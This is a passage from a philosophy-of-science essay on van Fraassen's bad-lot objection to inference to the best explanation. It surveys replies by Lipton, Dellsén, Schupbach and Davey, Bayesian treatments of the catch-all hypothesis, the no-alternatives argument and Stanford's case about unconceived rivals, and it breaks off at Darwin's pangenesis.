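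Dellsén also questions step 3 because it assumes that scientists arrived at their background theories by inference to the best explanation. Van Fraassen could deny this. But it doesn't matter much how scientists came to accept those theories, because somebody must have thought of them first. A bigger problem is that scientists can have thought of many true theories without being likely to think of the next one, as the failed search for Vulcan shows.

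Lipton acknowledged that he had not refuted van Fraassen's own view of science. To do that, he would have had to show that scientists can reliably judge whether a theory is empirically adequate only if their background theories are true, not merely empirically adequate. He suspected this but did not argue for it. Khalifa remarks in a note that, with further argument, the reasoning might even be reversed to refute the idea that one must take a realist view of background theories.

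Lipton's argument is stronger on what realists themselves must claim. They usually say that scientists' rankings follow the truth, so they must also say that scientists have "the knack of thinking of the truth". Lipton found this ability somewhat surprising, but far more plausible than the extreme ignorance that a consistent critic would have to accept. Nor can realists say that scientists rank perfectly, because all of the scientists' background beliefs would then have to be true. This part of the argument survives Dellsén's reply, but it establishes only what realists have to defend and gives no evidence for it.

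Wray continued the argument in his 2018 book, *Resisting Scientific Realism*. According to Ruhmkorff's review, one theme of Wray's answer to Lipton is that even if the qualities scientists look for in a theory do point towards the truth, they show only that the best theory is more likely to be true than its competitors. According to Hudson's 2019 review, Wray bases his case against privilege on history, because scientists have often accepted successful theories that later turned out to be false.

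Mizrahi, in *The Argument from Underconsideration and Relative Realism*, objects that privilege need not be mysterious. Chefs with no special gift who only rank desserts against one another can still have good reason to think the winner is delicious, because chefs improve with training and practice. He thinks scientists improve in the same way, by learning from their predecessors' mistakes and using better instruments. The analogy overlooks that practice helps chefs because they can taste the dessert. Scientists can find out that a prediction has failed, but they cannot similarly check whether the true theory about something unobservable was among those they considered.

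Lipton thought his point about background theories also weakens the argument from ties, according to which some theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of, always fits the evidence as well as the accepted one. Scientists who cannot choose between tied theories may still rank the others correctly, but he argued that even this requires a mostly true background. So ties could not show that accepted theories may be arbitrarily far from the truth. A sceptic might respond by comparing whole bodies of belief, which leaves no background to appeal to. Lipton replied that scientists do not work this way, and that a body of belief includes beliefs about what counts as evidence for what, so no neutral standard remains for comparing whole bodies. Even if he is right, a theory with an equally good rival is still too improbable to believe. At most, a realist could believe that both theories are approximately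 true, and only if they are similar enough for that.

### Form and material

Schupbach's 2014 defence distinguishes the form of an inference from the material put into it. Modus ponens, which infers "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", may easily give a false conclusion when its premises are false, but nobody takes that to be a flaw in modus ponens. As Dellsén reports the argument, Schupbach thinks that a form of inference should be judged by whether it "preserves good material content", and that a candidate set without the truth in it is bad material. The bad-lot objection would then concern the material, and it would apply to any other form of inference as well.

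Dellsén and Davey both complain that Schupbach does not explain what preserving good material content means. Dellsén responds with a dilemma. On one horn, Schupbach means the ordinary standard for non-deductive inference, that true premises should make the conclusion probable. The inference to the prank in the cheese story fails this standard. The listed hypotheses are not premises, so a bad lot can make the conclusion improbable without making any premise false. Modus ponens cannot lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion, so the comparison with modus ponens fails.

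Alternatively, Schupbach may want to judge the inference on the assumption that the list contains a true hypothesis. He does write that containing one is part of what makes the material good. Bad lots then cannot count against the form of the inference, but Dellsén shows that the same standard would approve of plainly bad reasoning. Suppose that a man has proposed ten explanations of a plane crash and investigators have refuted nine of them. If we assume that at least one of the ten is true, it must be the tenth, so this standard would count accepting it as good reasoning, even though the man's record is a reason to distrust him.

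The standard also gives the wrong result for deduction. Take the argument "If it is raining, the match is off, so the match is off", and assume that at least one of "it is raining" and "the match is off" is true. If it is raining, the premise implies that the match is off. Otherwise, the match is off by assumption. The assumption therefore guarantees the conclusion, even though the argument is invalid. Dellsén adds that van Fraassen was almost certainly using the ordinary standard, so meeting a different one would not answer him.

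Inference to the best explanation can fail even the more lenient test. In van Fraassen's horse race, horse No. 1 would have only a one-in-three chance of winning even if one of the six horses were certain to win.

Schupbach has also suggested that the inference may have had an unspoken premise all along, namely that the list contains the true hypothesis, since it is doubtful that anyone would infer the best explanation without already being convinced of this. This is plausible as a description of how people reason, but an unspoken premise needs as much support as a stated one. In *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, Schupbach (2023) argues that philosophers have been too quick to weaken the inference, for instance by allowing it only when the best explanation is good enough. He is right that a bad lot does not discredit every inference of this form. Someone with independent reason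 to think that the list contains the truth can use the inference safely if the best explanation is much better than the others.

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that van Fraassen confuses two kinds of rationality. An ideally rational person knows every logically possible theory that would explain the data, whereas an epistemically rational person knows only those that someone has formulated. Shaffer takes van Fraassen's first premise to be that the truth is always more likely to lie among the unformulated theories, and his second to be that it is therefore irrational to accept the best formulated one. The first premise is false for an ideally rational person, because no theory remains unformulated, and Shaffer says the second is false for an epistemically rational person. He concludes that van Fraassen can make both premises look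 true only by switching from one kind of rationality to the other.

Van Fraassen and his co-authors had already disowned the first premise in 1997. Shaffer mostly just asserts that the second premise is false for people with limited knowledge. If someone knows of six horses in a race and thinks the winner is probably not among them, it would be irrational for her to believe that her favourite of the six will win. She can see this without knowing the other horses. Shaffer ends by calling such conclusions rational because they are "the most likely of the currently formulated alternatives". Van Fraassen never denied that people could be entitled to this comparison. But as Shaffer states it, the inference has the stronger conclusion that the best theory is likely to be true.

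Khalifa makes a more promising suggestion about the burden of proof, though he does not use it to defend realism. His account of explanatory inference follows a default-and-challenge model of justification, on which people are entitled to some beliefs without defending them until someone gives a proper reason for doubt. If the belief that a list contains the truth could have this status, a scientist would not need to argue for it in advance. Khalifa also accepts Stanford's point that a critic needs more than the bare possibility of a missing theory, since that worry alone would be as idle as the worry that scientists are brains in vats. The critic has to find grounds for doubt in the history of science, and any entitlement to trust the list would last only until he did.

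## Rules and probabilities that allow for unlisted hypotheses

If nobody can show that the hypotheses under consideration usually include the true one, defenders of inference to the best explanation can change the rule instead. Dellsén calls such changes revisionary and thinks defenders should concentrate on them. Some philosophers would set stricter conditions for inferring the best available hypothesis, and others would draw a weaker conclusion from its being the best. A third group works with probabilities and adds the unlisted hypotheses to the calculation as a single entry.

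### Asking more of the winner

In the most popular amendment, the philosopher Alan Musgrave suggested in 1988 that the best explanation must also be satisfactory, meaning good enough in its own right, before we infer it. This rules out the inference of the listener who blames a prank for her missing cheese, because an elaborate prank is not a satisfactory explanation of scratching in the wall.

Dellsén objects that nobody has explained what makes an explanation satisfactory. It is already hard to say how simplicity, scope and the other virtues combine when people compare two hypotheses. Musgrave's requirement also needs an absolute scale for each virtue and a way to total the scores for every hypothesis that anyone might propose. Davey adds that the threshold can't be set so that a hypothesis passes only when people are already justified in believing it, because the rule would then be redundant.

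Some philosophers also require the best explanation to be much better than the runner-up, and say that people should look for more evidence before choosing between two that are almost equally good. Neither requirement would have stopped Davey's man in the filthy kitchen, who had only one plausible hypothesis. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses would not help either, since an angry man might think of seven before he thought of the other roommate.

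A threshold therefore protects people from lists on which everything is far-fetched, but not from lists that omit something equally good or better, which is the more serious danger in science. Newton's theory of gravitation would have passed any threshold that a nineteenth-century astronomer was likely to set, yet general relativity was on no one's list.

### Concluding less

People can also keep the ranking and conclude only that the top-ranked hypothesis is more probable than each of its listed rivals. A bad lot cannot undermine this conclusion, because the ratio between the probabilities of the doctor's leading diagnosis and the runner-up is the same whatever illnesses she has overlooked.

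For some decisions the comparison is enough. If she can give only one of three harmless drugs, and each works against a different one of the three diagnoses, she should give the drug for the leading diagnosis. The comparison is not enough if the drug is dangerous, because both diagnoses could be improbable. Probabilities of 0.07 and 0.02 would give the same ratio. Replacing "true" with "approximately true" is a smaller concession, but it helps only if something on the list is close to the truth.

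Dellsén prefers a version that he traces to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who usually called explanatory reasoning "abduction". On this view, the inference identifies which available hypothesis people should adopt as a working hypothesis. They organise further investigation around it but do not have to believe it. Dellsén accepts that a working hypothesis from a bad lot will be false, but argues that the objection does not undermine the rule, because an investigator can do no better than to be guided by the best hypothesis she has.

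The doctor can sometimes do better by looking for new hypotheses. She gave a probability of 0.40 to illnesses not on her list, almost as much as to her leading diagnosis, so a broad set of tests might be a better use of her time than a test for that diagnosis alone. She might also test a less probable diagnosis first because the test is cheap or the illness is urgent. So people who use the Peircean version still have to estimate the probability of the hypotheses they have left out, although mistakes in that estimate matter less when nobody has to believe the winning hypothesis.

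This version fits the search for Vulcan well, since an unseen planet was a sensible thing to look for after the discovery of Neptune. But it gives up what realists wanted from the inference. The early defenders of the germ theory wanted people to believe that germs exist, not just to study them.

### Davey's two conditions

Davey keeps the strong conclusion but requires more of people before they draw it. Under his rule, anyone who is justified in believing certain things about a hypothesis is also justified in believing the hypothesis, and he sets out to identify what those things are. The rule is not that the best explanation is true, or even that it usually is.

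He first widens the set of rivals. The winner must be the best of all *easily available* explanations, including those a person has not thought of but could find by calm reflection, by opening a textbook, or by asking a physicist standing next to her. Davey admits that the idea is vague, but it gives clear answers in some cases. Ptolemy's astronomy was easily available to the ancient Greeks, but general relativity was not. By this standard, the man in the kitchen was not justified in thinking that he had the best explanation, because he ignored an easily available one.

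Davey calls such cases easy bad lots, because a little diligence would have prevented them. Diligence does not require examining every rival. An expert might judge from a large sample of them, or from the fact that many ingenious people have long tried and failed to find something better.

In a hard bad lot, people have been diligent and are justified in thinking that one explanation is the best easily available, but they are not justified in believing it. Davey's historical example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of transverse waves. In the 1820s and 1830s, physicists conceded that the theory explained various optical phenomena better than any available rival, but many did not believe it. David Brewster asked how it could account for the particular ways substances such as chromium and gold interact with light.

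Davey also invents a case in which someone searches for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife is poorly known. She finds nothing in a quick daytime search, but Bigfoot might be nocturnal, hear people coming, or hibernate. She searches at night and in summer, hides cameras, and still finds nothing. At some point the best easily available explanation of her failure is that Bigfoot does not live there. But she keeps finding unfamiliar plants and animals. For all she knows, some of the forest's animals can flee faster than any she has met, or its habitable part is much larger than she thinks. Unlike Brewster, she has no particular reason to expect a better explanation, but she also has no reason to think that none will turn up.

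Davey therefore adds a second condition. Someone is justified in believing a hypothesis if she is justified in believing both

1. that it is the best of all easily available explanations, and
2. that it would remain the best if scientific inquiry were to continue freely.

The second condition covers comparison with explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The word "freely" excludes cases in which a hypothesis would stay ahead only because a dictator had banned research. Davey thinks these conditions make the threshold and the margin unnecessary, because nobody could be justified in expecting a hypothesis to stay ahead if it is weak or only slightly better than its rivals.

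In an earlier draft, *There are No Bad Lots*, he gave only the first condition and denied that hard bad lots exist. He argued that the explorer was not even justified in thinking her explanation the best available, since she could not expect it to remain the best. The final version is more convincing, because nothing seems wrong with her ranking when she makes it.

The amended rule avoids the counterexamples, but its second condition contains much of the premise that van Fraassen said was missing. People need some view of what unformulated rivals are like before they can expect a hypothesis to remain better than them. Davey's rule specifies what they may infer once they have a justified view. He argues separately that they often can have one, since old explanations frequently survive changes of theory. For example, he considers Newton's explanation of the planets' motions still correct because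 general relativity yields Newton's mechanics in certain limits.

However, Newton's law survived only as an approximation. General relativity replaced Newton's gravitational force with the curvature of space and time. Davey thinks that successes such as the prediction of Neptune should convince people that a rival as good as Newton's law is extremely unlikely. An astronomer who reasoned this way in 1850 and believed in the force would have been wrong. Davey can reply that a justified belief may be false, but his example then gives realists little reassurance about unobservable things.

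The rule also ties justification to what people will be able to find out. Suppose an asteroid destroys the forest. No new evidence can arrive, so it is easier to be confident that "there was no Bigfoot" will remain the best explanation of the failed search. Davey accepts that it is then easier to be justified in believing it, because inquiry has reached a natural stopping point. This seems wrong, because the asteroid provides no evidence about what used to live in the forest and so should not make the explorer more willing to believe that Bigfoot didn't live there. A similar problem would arise if, as Mill feared, the true explanation were one that human minds cannot conceive. A false hypothesis could then remain the best available explanation forever.

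Davey raises the objection that his rule may be redundant. He thinks people can meet the second condition when a hypothesis has survived what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false. But someone who knows that a hypothesis has passed such a test already has a strong reason to believe it, without comparing explanations. He leaves open whether this objection succeeds.

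Mayo's examples do show how people can exclude hypotheses without listing them. A single clue can clear every suspect over six feet tall, including those the police have never heard of. The French physicist Jean Perrin did something similar with Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. If anything outside the liquid caused the motion, the particles would move in a specified coordinated pattern. Perrin found only uncoordinated movement. Every hypothesis in this large class made the same prediction, so his result excluded all of them, but it excluded nothing outside the class. To test a theory severely against *every* rival, one has to know how probable the result would be if the theory were false in some way or other, and probability theory has difficulty with that too.

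### The catch-all hypothesis

The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that none of the stated hypotheses is true. Adding it to a list guarantees that the list contains the truth, so it seems to be a simple way to allow for hypotheses no one has thought of. People would give it a prior probability and update it like any other hypothesis.

They cannot do this because the catch-all has no definite likelihood. Its likelihood is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses in it give the evidence, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. Nobody can calculate this average without knowing what the hypotheses are. A doctor can say how often measles causes a rash, but not how probable the rash would be if the patient had an illness the doctor had never heard of.

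Suppose that two listed hypotheses have priors of 0.45 and 0.35 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves a prior of 0.20 for the catch-all. Prior times likelihood is 0.36 for the first and 0.07 for the second. For the catch-all it is 0.20 times an unknown likelihood, so the posteriors from Bayes' rule depend on that likelihood.

| Likelihood of the catch-all | Posterior of the first hypothesis | Posterior of the second hypothesis | Posterior of the catch-all |
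|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The first hypothesis could be nearly certain or only a little more probable than not. But it is always about 5.1 times (0.36 ÷ 0.07) as probable as the second, because the unknown number changes both probabilities in the same proportion.

No likelihood can exceed 1, so the first hypothesis's posterior cannot be lower than 0.57. But this minimum depends on the catch-all's prior of 0.20, which is itself a guess. If that prior were 0.50, and the two listed hypotheses shared the rest in the same proportions as before, the first hypothesis's posterior could be as low as 0.29.

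According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2016), Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should keep the catch-all on the list as a sign of open-mindedness but should not give it a numerical prior. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that stating the catch-all's likelihood would amount to predicting the future history of science. He recommended that scientists compare theories in pairs, using the ratio of their posteriors, in which the catch-all cancels out. This method is usable, but it in effect gives the weakened conclusion again, since scientists learn which theory is more probable but not how probable it is.

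In 1992 John Earman discussed a more ambitious use of the catch-all, in which its prior is a reserve for theories that nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new theory, scientists "shave off" part of the reserve for it without changing the probabilities of the older theories. Earman was dissatisfied with this proposal because the reserve keeps shrinking. If it starts at 0.20 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first receives 0.10, the second 0.05 and the fifth about 0.006. A theory would start with a low probability merely because somebody thought of it late. He also doubted that shaving off adequately describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from the old ones.

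### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence is in

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine Shimony's refusal to give the catch-all a number with Earman's shaving off, and call the result open-minded Bayesianism. They illustrate it with a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. She assumes that the strips work perfectly, and that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not.

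All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand, if it is careless. If she thought the two equally probable beforehand, she should now consider a careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

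Standard Bayesian updating cannot accommodate this thought. The probabilities of the two kitchens already add up to one, so a third hypothesis has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Clark Glymour pointed out a further problem in 1980. Once someone has taken evidence into account, updating on it again changes nothing, so old evidence apparently cannot support a new theory. But the inspector seems right to think that the five positives support contamination, without needing to order a sixth dish.

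Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend that the inspector calculate as usual while her list stays the same, but treat every probability as conditional on the truth being on that list. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she starts again. She takes a prior for it out of the catch-all's unstated prior, scales down the other hypotheses in proportion, and applies Bayes' rule to the old evidence with the longer list. The ratio between the two kitchens' probabilities stays the same.

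With equal priors for all three hypotheses, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. An equal prior is high for contamination, but even a prior of 1 per cent gives it a final probability of about 98 per cent. The probability of a careless kitchen falls from near certainty to less than 2 per cent, although she has not tested anything else. The new figure is just as conditional on the list of hypotheses as the old one. If the kitchen had put the same infected sauce on all five dishes, good strips would have given the same result.

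Guessing the catch-all's prior may help little, because even a small prior can overturn a conclusion when every listed hypothesis makes the evidence very improbable. Suppose the inspector's original list had included a catch-all with a prior of one in a thousand. If the catch-all's likelihood were 1, the careless kitchen would have a posterior of only about 14 per cent.

Wenmackers and Romeijn mention that people typically propose a new hypothesis in response to surprising evidence, but they leave the decision to do so outside their model. Surprise is only a rough guide to when a new hypothesis is needed. Davey's angry man would have expected a mess in the kitchen from the roommate he blamed, so nothing prompted him to look further. Any particular sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin is extremely improbable, but that is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

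They acknowledge that the method tells people what to believe only on the temporary supposition that the true theory is among those they are considering. They avoid Earman's difficulty because the prior for unlisted theories has no stated value and so cannot run out, and they suggest that humble people may think of this prior as extremely close to one. But every listed theory would then have a probability close to zero. Scientists could still compare theories and revise their comparisons, but they would have no reason to believe any of them.

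*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) objects that the proposal by Wenmackers and Romeijn loses a guarantee that standard Bayesian updating provides. Under certain conditions, someone who uses standard updating and has the true hypothesis on the list is guaranteed to make predictions that approach those of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. The proposal loses this guarantee because people can keep inventing false hypotheses tailored to the data they already have, and each one can displace the true one for a while. The paper offers a "forward-looking" version that restores a form of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no advantage for fitting data that came in before anyone proposed it.

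Under that repair, the inspector could no longer count her five positives in favour of contaminated strips, and would need another test, such as testing a strip in clean water. This is a sensible precaution when hypotheses are easy to adjust to the data, but she hardly needs it, because the idea that strips can be contaminated was not tailored to her results.

### When a failed search is evidence

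None of these methods estimates how much people have left out. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, argue that scientists can sometimes get evidence about this from their own failure to find rivals. Davey had a similar idea when he mentioned the many failed attempts to improve on an accepted explanation, and Dawid and colleagues formalize it as a theorem.

They have in mind fields where theories make distinctive predictions far beyond what present experiments can test, such as string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny strings. Physicists also reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles can have mass. From the 1980s they were confident that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider would find some version of it, though not any particular version, because nobody had found another way to explain the data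 within the accepted type of theory.

The argument is that if a theory has few possible rivals, scientists who search for one are more likely to find none, and the theory is more likely to be right. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few rivals, which in turn makes the theory more probable.

Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few rivals or many. Its probability is 0.6 if there are few and 0.1 if there are many, so its overall probability is 0.35. The chance that scientists find no rival is 0.8 if there are few and 0.3 if there are many, so the overall chance is 0.55. After a failed search, the probability that there are few rivals is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.73. The theory's probability then rises to 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.46.

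The gain of about 0.11 comes from multiplying four numbers and dividing by the chance of a failed search:

gain = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 0.55

If any of the four were zero, the failed search would make no difference. The general theorem allows any number of rivals and depends on five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, learning whether scientists have found one tells us nothing more about the theory.
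2. The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty of the problem, which here includes how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.
3. A larger number of rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of rivals never makes the theory more probable.
5. For at least two numbers of rivals that are both possible, the smaller one makes the theory more probable and, at some level of difficulty, makes a failed search more likely.

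The theorem holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, provided she is not certain of it. The number of rivals depends on how theories are counted. Dawid and colleagues count theories that make the same predictions as one theory, because otherwise, they say, one could always construct infinitely many rivals that no observation could tell apart. They also ignore differences in detail, such as the exact value of a parameter. So they conclude only that a theory is more likely to be right about all past and future observations, which does not guarantee that it is true. The argument does not help a realist choose between Bohm's mechanics and ordinary quantum mechanics, which they count as one theory.

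They also examine how beliefs about the number of rivals change. Someone can be nearly certain that there are only a few and still have an infinite *expected* number, because small chances of enormous numbers can make the average infinite. Evidence can make an infinite expectation finite if the probability of that evidence falls quickly enough as the number of rivals grows, but no evidence can make a finite expectation infinite. This asymmetry is only partly reassuring, because evidence can still raise the expected number from three to three million.

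The most important limitation, which Dawid and colleagues point out themselves, is that a failed search may show only that the problem is too hard for present-day scientists. Suppose that in the example the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the chance of a failed search is 0.95 with few rivals and 0.55 with many. If it is easy, the chances are 0.65 and 0.05. These average to the 0.8 and 0.3 used before, so the theory's probability still rises from 0.35 to 0.46. But the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.68, a slightly larger proportional increase. Having few rivals and having a hard problem both explain the failure, and the theorem does not determine which hypothesis gains more.

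Difficulty also casts doubt on the first assumption. If a problem is too hard for the scientists working on it, the theory they did come up with is less likely to be right, however many rivals there are. A failed search for rivals would then support the theory by suggesting that there are few of them, but also count against it by suggesting that the problem is hard. The theorem as stated does not cover this case. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without the second assumption, which holds whether harder problems tend to have more or fewer solutions. But that does not settle whether difficulty makes the existing theory less likely to be right.

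Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, also questions the argument's starting probabilities. As Dawid (2021) summarises the objection in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, the argument significantly supports a hypothesis only for people who have adjusted their priors for the number of rivals in an implausible way. Dawid replies that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful field of research.

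The result in the example depends heavily on the priors. It started with even chances of few and many rivals, which favours the argument. For someone who gave few rivals one chance in ten, the failed search would raise the theory's probability only from 0.15 to 0.21. Starting at nine chances in ten, the rise would be from 0.55 to 0.58, because she was already fairly confident that rivals were few. However long the search goes on, it cannot raise the theory's probability above 0.6, the value it would have if rivals were certainly few. Starting from even chances, a failed search would make the theory more probable than not only if such a failure were more than four times as likely with few rivals as with many.

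van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot convince anyone who does not already accept that a theory can gain support from something other than its predictions. Dawid and colleagues think that only a dogmatic sceptic, who is certain that there are infinitely many rivals, can resist the conclusion. But an empiricist can also resist it by rejecting the fifth assumption, that is, by denying that the number of rivals nobody has found should affect her confidence in a theory. Denying this would be strange in medical diagnosis, since a doctor who learns that only two illnesses cause a certain rash should become more confident in each of them. It is easier to deny in fundamental physics, where nobody has ever been able to count the possible theories.

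Dawid and colleagues admit that, without further constraints, scientists with different priors will disagree about how much a failed search supports a theory. They tentatively propose basing the prior for a new theory on what earlier cases in the same research programme show about the number of rivals. If similar theories in the programme have repeatedly made successful predictions, they probably had few rivals, since otherwise scientists would not so often have hit on the right one. They also think this reasoning could support some inferences to the best explanation, when people have looked for another genuinely satisfactory explanation and found none. But an estimate based on the record has to include the failures as well as the successes, and in Stanford's cases scientists found no serious rival although there was one to find.

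## Evidence that scientists leave serious rivals off the list

A failed search for rivals supports a theory only if scientists tend to find serious rivals when there are any. Kyle Stanford thinks history shows that they often do not. *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (Stanford 2001) gives a short version of the argument. He then published studies of three nineteenth-century theories of heredity and brought everything together in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Van Fraassen had asked what reason anyone has to think that the truth is on the list, while Stanford offers a reason to think that the list leaves out serious rivals.

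Stanford targets eliminative inference, including the weaker kind in which scientists show the other theories to be improbable instead of refuting them. According to Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford thinks scientists often, and perhaps typically, reason this way.

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if scientists can be reasonably sure that they have considered all the likely, plausible or reasonable rivals.
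2. On fundamental questions about nature, past scientists repeatedly failed to think of rivals that their own evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted.
3. Present scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious rival.
4. So there are probably serious rivals to present theories that nobody has thought of, and scientists should not believe those theories merely because they have eliminated the others.

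The first step does not require scientists to list every logical possibility, but it is hard to say when they have considered enough rivals. Konstantinou (2022), in notes for a philosophy seminar, complains that "plausible" and "reasonable" are too vague to settle this. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) gives a clearer test for past science, with two conditions. The evidence available at the time must have confirmed the missed rival well, and the rival must have been serious enough that scientists later accepted it. The second condition excludes fanciful rivals, but it does not require the later theory to be true. Newton's mechanics was a serious rival to Descartes's even though physicists have since replaced it too.

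It also matters how well the evidence has to support the missed rival. Suppose scientists have thought of one theory and missed one rival, and one of the two must be true. If the two are equally probable, the theory has a probability of one half. If the theory is ten times as probable as the rival, its probability is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent, and scientists can reasonably go on believing it. It would take ten missed rivals of that kind to bring its probability down to one half. In a footnote to the book, Stanford says that strictly he needs only rivals that the available evidence does not effectively rule out. That standard would admit the weak rivals too. Unless there are many of them, his argument depends on the stricter standard, which requires the evidence to support the rival roughly as well as the accepted theory.

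### Ties that end and come back

Other philosophers had tried to base the case against realism on permanent underdetermination, the claim that every theory has a rival that makes exactly the same predictions. Stanford argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination that these attempts fail. André Kukla proposed several ways to make such a rival for any theory. The rival could be that the theory's observable consequences are all true but the theory itself is false, that the world obeys the theory only while someone is watching, or that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make the theory look true. Stanford replies that these are variations on Descartes's evil demon, and that they pose no special problem for science because they cast as much doubt on chairs as on electrons.

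Another method generates rivals from one particular theory, such as Newton's physics, by varying the undetectable speed of the universe as a whole. Stanford answers that Newton's theory itself implies that nobody could have evidence about this speed, so a careful Newtonian would have no opinion about it, and that someone who believed in the wrong speed would still be right about almost everything else. He accepts that physics contains a few convincing examples of rival theories that evidence could never decide between, but thinks they are too few to support a conclusion about science in general.

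Stanford therefore uses a weaker notion of underdetermination, which he takes from the philosopher Lawrence Sklar. Underdetermination is transient if two theories make different predictions but the evidence collected so far supports both about equally well. One transient tie is not a great threat to realism, since scientists can wait for evidence that may break it. Transient underdetermination becomes a threat if it is also recurrent, which means that whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, it has at least one such rival. The rival need not be the same each time, but when new evidence defeats one, the accepted theory or its replacement is already tied with another.

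Foucault's experiment of 1850, for example, favoured the wave theory of light over the particle theory, the two theories physicists already had. It did not favour the wave theory over the quantum theory of light, which also implies that light travels more slowly in water than in air, and which nobody would propose for another half century. A physicist who suspended judgement until the experiment and then believed the wave theory would have believed a theory that was already tied with one nobody had yet proposed.

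Many philosophers are not troubled by rivals that nobody can name. Philip Kitcher asked critics of realism to produce a rival explanation first, so that scientists could judge whether it was serious enough to weaken their confidence. Stanford agrees that the bare possibility of a rival is no reason for doubt, and he grants that the evidence supports present theories much better than any rival anyone has produced. But people can have good evidence that something exists without being able to identify it. An author who has found new misprints in her book at each of five readings should expect to find more at a sixth, although she cannot say on which page.

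Duhem raised the worry before Stanford did, asking in his discussion of Foucault's experiment, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" He thought physics was the only science with a serious problem of this kind. Sklar raised it as a general problem in 1975, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes Stanford's 2001 paper as reviving it. In *Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?* (1981), Sklar wrote that there were vast numbers of respectable hypotheses nobody had yet thought of. Ruhmkorff reports that Stanford criticised him for assuming this without argument. Stanford was equally critical of Shimony and Earman, who had supposed that scientists could limit the range of plausible theories by assumption.

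Theologians made similar arguments much earlier. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas wrote that astronomers' hypotheses need not be true even if they fit the appearances, because some other account that people had not yet understood might fit them too. In 1632 Galileo had one of his characters present Pope Urban VIII's argument that God could have produced the tides in many ways that human minds cannot conceive.

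### Judging the theorists rather than the theories

Realists already had to answer another argument from history, the pessimistic induction, which philosophers usually associate with a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan. The argument is that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. A common reply is that today's theories are much more successful, making more precise predictions about a wider range of things, so the fate of earlier theories may be a poor guide to theirs.

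Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not* distinguishes Stanford's induction from an older argument that uses the failure of past theories to raise doubts about present ones. Stanford's induction concerns the cognitive capacities of theorists. He can accept that theories have improved enormously while denying that scientists have become better at thinking of every serious rival.

Suppose a mechanic has told a customer three times that he has ruled out every possible fault but one, and each time the cause has turned out to be something he hadn't thought of. By the fourth visit he has better instruments, and the car runs better than ever. The customer could reasonably expect fewer breakdowns, but she would still have little reason to believe him when he says that only one fault is possible.

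The pessimistic induction concludes that present theories are probably false, while Stanford concludes that scientists should not trust a particular way of arriving at theories. His argument therefore does not apply to a theory that they can support in some other way. He can also use it to answer people who say that a theory's success shows it to be true, since a very successful theory can still have a rival that would have been just as successful.

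In the book, Stanford suggests that the historical record is evidence that human beings in general are bad at exhausting the serious possibilities. He contrasts us with imaginary "cognitive supercreatures" who would think of every possible explanation of a set of phenomena. *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (Sample 2015) quotes a condition he attaches to this conclusion, that the pattern is a general challenge to realism unless it depends on peculiarities of the people or the period involved. The third step of his argument therefore depends heavily on which people and which period he studied.

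### Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity

Stanford chose biology because he expected unconceived rivals to be hardest to find there, whereas theoretical physics seemed too easy. He also chose scientists who shared many basic assumptions with biologists today, such as the rejection of vitalism (the view that living things contain a special vital force). So if those scientists missed a modern idea, it was not because their whole picture of nature excluded it. The three theories he examined all date from a period of about 25 years in the late nineteenth century.

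Charles Darwin published the first of them, pangenesis, in 1868. Hodge (2010) calls natural selection and pangenesis Darwin's only two completely general theories, covering all animals and plants. Darwin wanted a single explanation for why offspring resemble their parents, why ancestral traits sometimes reappear after skipping generations, and how some animals regrow lost limbs. He also wanted it to explain how parents could pass on characteristics they had acquired during their lives, which he and many other biologists then believed happened.

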